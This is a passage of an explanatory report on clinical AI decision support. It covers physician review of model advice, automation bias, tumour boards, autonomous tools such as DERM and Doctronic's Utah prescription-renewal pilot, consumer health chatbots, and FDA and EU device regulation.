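The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and the least information was available. By admission, it was ahead of the better physician by two patients out of 76. Tumour boards have a lot of information about each patient, so the lead on arrival is more relevant to a model used early in the referral chain.

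On the five treatment cases from Goh and colleagues' second trial, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, and o1-preview scored more than twice as high as either. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. OpenAI has since replaced o1 several times.

The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Dropping "superhuman" from the published title was wise, partly because o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, which matter most in someone like Ruth.

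No physician reviewed the model's answers in this study, so the study gives no estimate of *d* or *f*. But its results suggest that models are moving down the rows of the first table, where each row leaves the reviewer less room for error.

### What a written case leaves out

Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, doesn't think it supports replacing doctors. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he told Narang that he examines patients, hears the hesitation in their voices, reads old records and calls other people. The models work well with information that a physician has collected, but he considers them poor at the rest of this work. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that he also said the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had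 spent a month in hospital. Many cancer patients' records are at least that long.

A serious objection to the trials is that physician and model have exactly the same information on a written case, so the physician can catch an error only by reasoning better than the model. Ruth's family doctor would catch some errors by knowing about her heart trouble and the pills she stops taking. In practice *d* could therefore be well above 34%.

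How far above depends on who reviews the model's output. Ruth's family doctor and surgeon have both met her, but a supervisor who approves AMIE's messages has only a transcript, and at some boards nobody present has met the patient. The less a reviewer knows beyond what the model was given, the more their position resembles that of the reviewers in the trials.

Patients' wishes also complicate the calculation. When Ruth refuses the drug that could numb her fingertips, her surgeon departs from the recommended plan. A study that scores plans against a list of correct treatments would count this as a good answer wrongly overridden. In real hospitals, some of the overrides counted in *f* will be physicians properly respecting a patient's wishes.

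Accountability is a good reason to have a physician in charge of a patient's care, because the patient can ask her surgeon why they chose an operation and complain if the answer is poor. But it has no bearing on whether the surgeon notices a wrong recommendation from the model.

### Better displays

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes an attempt to help physicians decide when to be suspicious of a model's advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour depended on the average rating that three language models from different families had given the advice.

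Physicians with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most encouraging result so far, because the traffic light improved physicians' judgement and was not just a warning to be careful.

This result may not carry over to real errors, because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves and other models had no particular reason to share them. Kim and colleagues found that models often share the mistakes another model makes on its own. If all three raters share ChatGPT's mistake, the light turns green, and a physician who had doubts may drop them. A fairer test would use errors the model made itself.

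*AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

### Losing the skill to check

Physicians may also get worse at catching errors as they use the software. The evidence comes mainly from software that marks polyps during colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion* discusses a 2025 study of 19 endoscopists that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

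In 1,000 colonoscopies, that would mean finding growths in 60 fewer patients. If Ruth's gastroenterologist had come to rely on the software's marks, Ruth would be worse off on a day when it was down.

The study was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting polyps is also a visual habit, and the skill of judging a treatment plan may not fade in the same way. But a hospital that depends on physicians to catch a model's errors should want to know whether they are getting worse at it. If *d* dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 over several years, the limit on *f* for a model that is right in 90% of cases would fall unnoticed from 5.6% to 3.3%.

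Beginners are a harder problem than specialists who lose skills through disuse. A resident who has always been able to see the model's answer may never develop the judgement to question it. Making trainees commit to their own plan before they see the model's would preserve some practice, but it would take more time.

### Does a board check better than one physician?

All these experiments tested physicians one at a time. None gave advice with known errors to a tumour board and counted how many errors the board caught. The Manipal study comes closest. Its board saw Watson's recommendations after making its own decision, but nobody established which recommendations were wrong.

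Members of a tumour board have different expertise, so a pathologist can catch an error that a surgeon would miss. But more reviewers also mean more chances to object to good advice, and the overall effect depends on how the board handles objections.

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and each of a tumour board's five members independently objects to 30% of the model's wrong recommendations and 3% of its right ones. For simplicity, assume the board always chooses the right treatment after rejecting a wrong recommendation, and a wrong treatment after rejecting a right one.

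| Who decides | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| One physician | 30% | 3% | 903 |
| Board, one objection is enough | 83% | 14% | 856 |
| Board, majority must object | 16% | 0.03% | 916 |

A board that drops a recommendation whenever anyone objects catches most of the model's errors, but it does worst overall because it also rejects so much good advice. Majority voting does best overall, but it lets 84% of the errors through.

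Real boards do neither. A pathologist who objects can point to the slide, and the others can judge whether the objection holds up. If discussion sorts good objections from bad ones, a board could catch nearly as many errors as in the third row while losing less good advice. This is the best argument for giving the model's output to a board instead of a single physician. Discussion also takes time and requires members to speak up, which nurse specialists and coordinators seldom do at today's meetings. Members who assume that somebody else has checked the advice are not reviewing it independently.

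### A signature without a check

Critics worry that keeping a physician in the loop will become a formality. Hospitals would buy a model to save time, which works only if physicians spend less time on each case. Physicians would then approve whatever looks reasonable. When something went wrong, the physician would be blamed for the recorded approval, despite having had little time to check the decision.

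The software's log makes this worse. If Ruth's surgeon follows bad advice, they have made the same mistake as the model, but if they reject good advice, the log shows that they ignored the right answer on the screen. A cautious surgeon therefore has a reason to agree with the model even when they privately doubt it.

When Watson was criticised, Memorial Sloan Kettering responded that treatment decisions ultimately required the physician's judgement. This response shows how keeping a physician in the loop can let everyone else shift blame to the physician. Price's proposal to give clinicians clear and limited duties would at least match their responsibility to what they can do.

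AI agents make it harder for physicians to check the work meaningfully. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) warn in *AI agents in clinical practice* that an agent's mistakes can compound before a person steps in. They graded the evidence for about 30 agents, including Microsoft's tool for tumour boards. None had reached the grade that requires a prospective study of the agent's effect on care, and most had no peer-reviewed evaluation.

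A hospital can test whether its physicians check the model's advice by adding invented patients with wrong recommendations to the board's list and counting how many the board catches. It would reveal each test before anyone acted on the recommendation. The rate at which physicians override the model is not enough, because a low rate could mean either good advice or inattentive physicians. Estimating *d*, the share of wrong recommendations the board catches, to within ten percentage points takes about 100 invented cases. At two a week, this would take a year and use six minutes of meeting time each week. Knowing that any recommendation might be a test would probably also make members more alert.

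### Dividing the cases

Some researchers would no longer have physicians review every case. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. His team had found that the AI's advice helped uncertain clinicians when the AI was confident and worsened their performance when it was not.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It is confident in 700 and right in 679 of them (97%), which leaves 221 right answers among the other 300. If physicians working alone decided those 300 cases and got 240 right, the total would be 919 (679 + 240). In the board example, one physician reviewing all 1,000 cases got 903 right and had more than three times as many cases to review.

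The benefit depends on the model being more accurate when it is confident. If it isn't, it gets 630 of the 700 right, and with the physicians' 240 the total falls to 870, which is worse than using the model alone. In the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence was not a useful guide. A hospital can use past images to check whether confidence tracks accuracy in a narrow tool that reads chest X-rays, but it would have to check a generalist model separately for each task.

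Physicians can instead decide every case while the model checks for signs that they are going wrong. Rodman calls this the most obvious use for the technology, and AI Consult already works this way in Nairobi. Physicians stay in practice, and an alert interrupts them only when there is a disagreement. This design saves them no time, whereas Rajpurkar's division would spare them 700 cases in the example. However, no physician would see the 21 errors among those 700 before they reached patients.

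## Systems that work without a physician

Some health services already let software make decisions about patients whom no physician sees, as with a skin cancer tool in the UK and a prescription service in Utah. Many people also consult chatbots at home without a physician. Researchers in Ukraine have compared software with a tumour board.

### Skin lesions in the UK

UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, according to *Committee discussion* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and devices. Only 6% of the urgent referrals, or about 43,000 a year, turn out to be skin cancer.

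DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of a skin lesion and assesses whether it could be cancer. A hospital can have a dermatologist check the result or use the result without that check. DERM can then take a patient with a harmless-looking mole off the urgent pathway before any dermatologist has seen the photographs. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make decisions about skin cancer without oversight. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, it has a Class III CE mark, the European certification for the riskiest class of medical device.

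In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), NICE called for more research before the health service used DERM. During the consultation, one respondent pointed out that urgent referrals were rising by 11% a year while the number of training posts for dermatologists had fallen, and NICE acknowledged the unmet need. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence on whether it works and is worth the money. A review in March 2026 left the recommendations unchanged.

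Patients with brown or black skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) should have a dermatologist's review after DERM's assessment, as the company's founder explains (Daly, in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*). DERM can therefore assess other patients without a physician in the loop.

NICE concluded only that DERM "may be able to identify a cancer lesion with similar accuracy" to dermatologists who assess photographs remotely. To illustrate with invented accuracy figures, suppose DERM catches 95% of cancers and clears 60% of other lesions. If 60 of 1,000 people with urgent referrals have cancer, DERM would send 567 people home, including three with cancer.

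The share of cancers missed, three in 60, is more informative than the share of people sent home who did not have cancer. The company could truthfully give the second figure as 99.5%, but sending all 1,000 people home unseen would be right for 94%. If DERM assessed every urgent referral in the UK, it would miss about 2,200 cancers a year at that rate. Dermatologists looking at photographs would miss about as many if their accuracy really is similar, so the figure alone is not a reason to reject DERM. The type of cancer missed would also matter, since a missed melanoma is usually much more dangerous than a missed slow-growing basal cell carcinoma.

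Researchers can measure DERM's performance because it does one task with one kind of image, and a tissue sample can usually show whether the result was right. To estimate the share of cancers it catches to within two percentage points, they need about 460 cancers, or roughly 7,600 urgent referrals, which is how many the UK produces in four days. The lesions that DERM clears are harder to check, because surgeons rarely take tissue from a mole that looks harmless. A study must have dermatologists examine those patients too, or follow them long enough for a missed cancer to appear.

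A hospital could test a generalist model on photographs of moles in the same way, but a good result would not show whether the model would recognise why Ruth's anaemia mattered. Each new kind of question would need a separate test, and treatment advice often has no equivalent of a tissue sample to check it against. NICE could also name a group, defined by skin type, for whom DERM needed a physician's check, but nobody can list in advance all the patients for whom a generalist model's advice might be unreliable.

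DERM is therefore evidence against a blanket rule that a physician must see every case, but it is consistent with Derraz and colleagues' narrower concern about software that nobody can test for a fixed purpose.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American company, runs a chatbot that discusses almost any health complaint. In Utah, its AI has permission to do one job, which is renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The procedure is set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

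1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares it with the latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records.
2. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
3. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI. Otherwise a physician takes over.

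The AI that renews prescriptions in Utah cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, from hay fever tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a fee of $4 per renewal and malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

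Physicians withdraw in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The physician is in the loop in the first phase and on the loop after that. News reports describe the phases differently. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

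Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so its evidence so far comes from renewals that a physician approved, despite headlines about AI prescribing by itself.

The first five months of data look fairly good. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

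Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither physician thought appropriate on the information available. Without a physician, those 22 would go to the pharmacy, though most might be harmless. According to an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most.

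Doctronic's way of counting partly explains the 97%. Only disagreements went to a second physician, so the second review could only raise agreement, as it did when the Manipal board reconsidered its disagreements with Watson. A second physician might have questioned some renewals the first had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The reviewers judged each case on what the AI had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask.

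The sample is small for the decision that depends on it. If the 250 patients were spread evenly, there would be little more than one per drug. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83. If there was still no serious harm after the 1,000 patients of the second phase, that upper limit would fall to about one in 400, which could still mean many people harmed if blood pressure prescriptions were renewed this way across a whole state.

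Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about. That would make the service more useful, but it would also change the system the physicians had been checking. Some of the additional approvals would probably be wrong, and the earlier 97% figure would not show how many.

The strongest objections concern the chance to reassess the patient at each renewal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

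Suppose one of Ruth's heart pills is a blood thinner on Utah's list, and she asks for a renewal during the two months when she is tired. Anaemia is causing the tiredness, and the drug may be making her tumour bleed more. Doctronic's AI should ask about recent symptoms and refer her to a physician if she mentions the tiredness, but Ruth puts it down to overwork and doesn't mention it. Her family doctor might have noticed how pale she was.

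In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions are more thorough than what many patients get now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when it considers whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record. The state has since tightened its records requirements and removed one drug from the list, according to slides from the State of Utah.

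The benchmarks in the agreement compare the AI's decisions with physicians' reviews of them, not with ordinary renewals, so they don't show whether patients do better or worse renewing through Doctronic than in the usual way. A better test would randomly assign patients to one or the other, then count missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions in both groups.

In the agreement, Utah also promised not to discipline a physician who is the named prescriber for the AI's renewals but never deals with the patient. An injured patient can still sue the company. But the later phases are designed so that most renewals would carry the name of a physician who had not looked at them. Critics of keeping a physician in the loop fear this kind of empty signature.

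In October 2026 Utah announced further pilots for a second renewal service (August AI), pelvic physiotherapy plans and acne treatment. The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because it includes prescribing certain drugs, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a case presented at the launch that involved a different kind of tool, one that read records while a physician stayed in the loop. The software found a note in a young patient's long record that three male relatives had died suddenly before the age of 40. A surgeon confirmed the history with the patient, who then received treatment for a dangerous heart rhythm problem.

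### Chatbots at home

Utah allows Doctronic's AI only to renew prescriptions, and only for drugs on a set list. A general chatbot has no such limits when someone asks it whether to see a doctor, and no physician reviews its answer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having an illness described in writing. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they normally would, such as a search engine.

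| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better on either measure than people without one. Much of the models' medical knowledge did not reach the participants. They left out important details and did not always pick the right condition when a model listed several. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

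Even with the full description, the models on their own chose the right next step only a little more than half the time. Someone at home needs to know what to do next more than they need the name of the disease.

All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. AMIE, for instance, takes a history before it suggests anything. But developers would have to test this with real people, because Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly conversations with real people would go.

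A newer product made triage errors even without the conversation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. In some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes, for example, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was more likely to recommend less urgent care if the description said that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor.

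Many people would describe their illness that way. Ruth might type that she has been tired, that work has been busy and that her sister thinks she needs a holiday. A family doctor could be misled too, but would see her and could ask about her bowels. If the chatbot reassures her, nobody will check a sample of its conversations against a list of appointments, as someone in a health service could.

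These tests used written cases, so they don't show how many people come to harm. Some users would not have seen a doctor anyway, and a chatbot may persuade a few of them to go. Still, these chatbots are the closest existing example of generalist decision support without a physician, and the evidence for them is worse than for the narrower systems.

### Software in place of a tumour board

Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, asked whether software could replace the board. Their program puts American cancer guidelines, the patient's data and the doctor's question into a standard format. GPT-5.1 then proposes a treatment and scores how well it fits the guidelines and the patient. The program withholds the proposal if the score is below 80% or the check finds a critical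 safety problem. Having the model check its own proposal is a weak safeguard, since Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept errors they would make themselves.

The study covered 728 patients, most of them at four regional cancer hospitals in Ukraine. Decisions came from the board, from the software, or from both separately, with the board meeting again if the two decisions differed. The researchers then counted how often the diagnosis or treatment plan changed.

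| Who decided | Minutes per patient | Changed within one month | Changed within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 36.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Software | 22.4 | 9% | 24% |
| Board and software | 29.2 | 5% | 15% |

On these figures, software alone did about as well as a board of specialists with at least 15 years' experience. However, the data are compatible with a six-month difference anywhere from 12 percentage points fewer changes with the software to five points more.

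Changes of plan are also a poor measure of mistakes, because good doctors change the plan when an operation reveals that a cancer has spread, and a wrong plan that nobody questions counts as a success. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan did not analyse why plans changed, and they give no survival figures. They do not mention randomisation, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Other details are hard to explain. The cases date from January 2023 to October 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1 only in November 2025, so that version cannot have been used for them at the time. The average patient was under 38, which is remarkably young for a study in which lung cancer was the most common diagnosis. With board and software together, preparation took 26.9 minutes and the decision 4.9, which adds up to 31.8 minutes, not 29.2.

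The study excluded patients who were over 60, had a moderate or severe second illness, had cancer that had returned, or had doubts about AI. Ruth, who is 66 and has heart trouble, would probably not have qualified. These limits are sensible for a first study, but they exclude many of the patients for whom a board's judgement matters most.

Even taken at face value, the results favour adding the software to a board. That combination had the fewest changes, perhaps because the software caught errors or because the board looked again at every case where the two disagreed. The paper concludes that AI cannot replace the board. Replacing the board would not remove most of the work either. With software alone, preparing the case took 19.7 minutes and the decision about two, and people still had to produce the scans and pathology results.

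A fourth group, 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors at general and rural hospitals, is closer to the situation in which replacement would be most attractive. They used the software for 149 patients. Before the study, all of them needed more than half an hour to decide on a treatment plan. After six months, about two-thirds needed less. Almost all rated the software's help with treatment plans as good or very good, and 65% wanted to keep using it. But the paper does not report how often these patients' plans changed, so the results are very little evidence of whether the faster decisions were good.

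### When the alternative is no specialist

The best argument for systems that work without a physician starts with the care patients would otherwise get. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group in the state, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Requiring a specialist's approval does not protect patients who cannot reach a specialist, and leaves them with a long wait or a doctor who treats that cancer once a year. These patients are also easy to overlook, because a model's errors are recorded and attributed to it, while harm from waiting usually goes unrecorded.

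Suppose 1,000 people in a region have cancer and the only tumour board has time for 300. The board finds the right treatment for 90% of its patients, a model for 80% and a general doctor for 60%. These figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Right treatment per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Board for 300, general doctors for 700 | 690 |
| Model for everyone | 800 |
| Board for 300, model for 700 | 830 |

The model is worse than the board, but using it for the 700 patients without a board would give 140 more people the right treatment. Replacing the board as well would reduce that gain. Lack of access is therefore a much stronger reason to use a model where there is no board than to close an existing board.

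The argument against removing the physician is that a model's unchecked errors can do more harm than a doctor's. A flaw in a model can affect similar patients at every hospital that uses it, while a doctor with a bad habit harms only their own patients. A general doctor who feels unsure may try a gentler treatment or telephone a colleague, whereas a model may confidently recommend a dangerous drug. In the example, general doctors make 280 mistakes among the 700 patients and the model makes 140. If the model's mistakes did twice as much harm on average, its advantage would disappear.

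Errors are also most likely to go unnoticed where there is no specialist, as with Watson in Mongolia. A model cannot replace a missing pathologist or scanner, and if the tissue sample was misread, its advice will be wrong even if it follows the guidelines correctly.

The result depends mainly on how accurate general doctors are when working alone and how accurate the model is with the incomplete records those doctors have. The Ukrainian researchers could have estimated something close to both, because their study included rural doctors, real patients and experienced boards. If each doctor had written a plan before opening the software, a board could later have judged that plan and the software's without knowing which was which.

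## What the law and professional guidance require

Medical device law depends mostly on the use a company sells a product for. If Ruth's surgeon pastes her records into a general chatbot whose maker does not offer it for medical use, device rules hardly affect the chatbot. The surgeon and the hospital are responsible for what they do with its answer. Once a company sells software for diagnosis or treatment, its duties vary a good deal from country to country.

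Suppose a company sells hospitals software, built on a generalist model, that reads a patient's records and suggests treatments to the tumour board with reasons and sources. The board decides. An American hospital might be able to buy this software without any regulator having assessed it, but a European hospital could not, even though the software and the physicians' role are the same.

### The American exemption

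In 2016, Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as written reports, single test results and clinical guidelines.
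- It gives recommendations to health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The adviser's status therefore depends on details of its design. The "Can be exempt" entry in the table applies only if the board can also review the basis for the advice.

| What the adviser does | Probable status |
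|---|---|
| Reads the radiologist's report on Ruth's liver | Can be exempt |
| Compares the two liver scans itself | Device |
| Uses the result of an authorised mutation test | Can be exempt |
| Reads the file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine | Device |
| Ranks several suitable treatments | Can be exempt |
| Recommends only surgery when other treatments are also suitable | Device |
| Recommends only surgery when nothing else is suitable | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |

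The rule on images gives developers a reason to leave image analysis out of the adviser. If the radiologist's report did not mention Ruth's old scan, a text-only adviser could not detect that the spot had been there for four years. An adviser that compared the scans might detect this, but it would be a device. The agent that Ferber and colleagues built would also be a device, because it measures tumours on scans. A company can also sell text-based advice and image analysis in one product, and the FDA's review then concentrates on the function that is a device.

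### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published the revised guidance on 6 January without asking for public comment, then issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the revised guidance with the 2022 version. Under the 2022 version, software was treated as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a disease.

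Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the test under the new version, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency treats some risk scores the same way, including software that estimates the risk of complications in the year after a lung transplant. A similar score for Ruth's operation, based on her age and heart trouble, might well qualify.

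The new policy is less useful to a tumour board than it seems, because boards add most when several treatments are defensible, and in those cases an adviser that gives a single recommendation is still subject to device regulation. To stay within the policy, the adviser would have to identify which cases have only one suitable answer, which is close to the judgement that hospitals convene a board to make.

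The FDA also relaxed its expectations about disclosure. Developers can now describe their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and put the information most relevant to the decision first. A board with three minutes per patient would probably prefer this to a long technical document. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the change but wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also note that the FDA can withdraw its promise not to enforce a rule, so businesses can rely on that promise less than on an exemption in the statute.

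### Can a generalist model qualify?

In 2024, Derraz and colleagues wrote that generalist and large language models were excluded from the American exemption because they are hard to validate. The 2026 guidance contains no such exclusion. AI appears in it only as one of the methods a developer might have to describe. Freyer and colleagues list Glass Health, a broad decision-support product, as already being on the market without regulation.

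The condition about independent review is still a serious obstacle. In one of the guidance's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten hospitals suggests follow-up after a mammogram. This software is a device because physicians cannot see enough about the training data, the inputs or the factors that influenced each recommendation. The developer of a generalist model would struggle even more to supply this information, and may not know which training texts shaped the advice on Ruth's chemotherapy.

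In another example in the guidance, software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if it identifies the studies behind the ranking, provides the full reports and shows which studies best match the patient. A generalist model that searches a fixed library of trials and guidelines could display all of this, but displaying the studies does not prove that the model based its recommendation on them.

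On a strict reading, a generalist model can meet the conditions only if its developer limits it to text, accepted sources and recommendations that a physician can trace. A model that could also read Ruth's scans would lose the exemption for that function, although handling many kinds of data is part of what makes a model generalist. Derraz and colleagues' conclusion was too broad a description of the current guidance, but it may still hold for most of the models they had in mind.

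Under the guidance, physicians should also have enough time to review the basis for the advice. For this reason, the FDA regulates software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alarms, as a device. The agency cites automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure. Ruth's case isn't urgent, since the surgeon could wait a week, but her board may have only three minutes for it. The legal condition concerns what the developer intends users to be able to do, so a developer can meet it even if the board never opens a study.

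### An exam for generative devices

If the adviser does not qualify for the exemption, its developer must show the FDA that it is reasonably safe and effective. On 18 August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how it should judge devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* introduces a discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

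*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes the FDA paper's approach, under which the agency would assess each function on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information to acting without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. The tumour board adviser would be fairly low on the first scale and near the top of the second.

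The FDA might test only a sample of a device's abilities, an approach borrowed from medical exams. It suggests ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's role, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Developers would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. They could use past cases, run the software in the background with its output hidden, or conduct a clinical trial if the risk warranted one.

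This is a more practical way to test a model than requiring a separate trial for each of a thousand tasks, and it resembles Morrell and colleagues' comparison with nurse practitioners. But a model could do well in all ten areas and still fail on a case that a student would find easy. The FDA would test the finished product rather than the underlying model, so the test would at least be closer to what the tumour board would use.

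The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because pre-sale studies can bankrupt a small company. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how quickly monitoring would detect a problem.

Suppose independent clinicians check 100 of the adviser's recommendations each month, and an update to the underlying model doubles its rate of dangerous errors from 1% to 2%. The clinicians would find an average of two errors a month instead of one. If they raised an alarm only when they found four or more in a month, to keep false alarms rare, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the change each month. Detection would take about seven months on average, and in that time a board that discusses 40 patients a week would receive about 12 additional dangerous recommendations.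 Pooling checks from many hospitals would make the delay much shorter.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the FDA's digital health centre wants to turn the input into formal guidance. Until then, developers have to fit generative products into the existing regulatory system.

### How many products regulators have authorised

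By May 2025, the United States had authorised 1,016 medical devices that use AI, but Freyer and colleagues found that none of them was based on a large language model. The only two such devices they counted were in the EU and the UK. The FDA has since cleared at least one, UpDoc, on 23 December 2025 (FDA, 2025). The software helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, and its maker calls it the first cleared software to use language models that speak to patients (UpDoc, 2026).

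UpDoc has a much narrower role than a generalist adviser. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm, it carries out a treatment plan that a clinician has specified. Innolitics' *K253281 · Updoc, Inc* shows that the dose comes from fixed algorithms, within limits the clinician sets. The company's announcement gives a rather different impression, describing agents that complete tasks "autonomously". The FDA cleared UpDoc under an existing category for lung-function calculators.

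Not everyone counts UpDoc as a generative device. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement may be about whether a product counts if its language model handles the conversation while ordinary software calculates the dose. With UpDoc included, there are at least three known generative devices, and there may be others that no published count includes.

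In 2026 the FDA also gave "breakthrough" status to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. This status speeds up development and FDA review, but it does not authorize either company to sell its product.

### European device law and the AI Act

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice to professionals. Software that helps physicians choose a treatment is a medical device, even if it reads only text and a board makes the decision. The Medical Device Regulation puts such software in at least class IIa, the lower of the two middle risk classes. It falls in class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or serious deterioration, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The AI's mistakes could have any of these consequences for a cancer patient, so its developer should probably expect class IIb or III.

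A notified body, which is an independent organisation, would have to certify the adviser before sale. The developer also has to state an intended purpose and supply evidence for it. "Answer the board's questions" is not specific enough to test, but "suggest treatments for adults with bowel cancer, based on current guidelines" probably is. Software that merely collects Ruth's reports might fall outside device law. Freyer and colleagues think some tools for writing discharge letters may do so.

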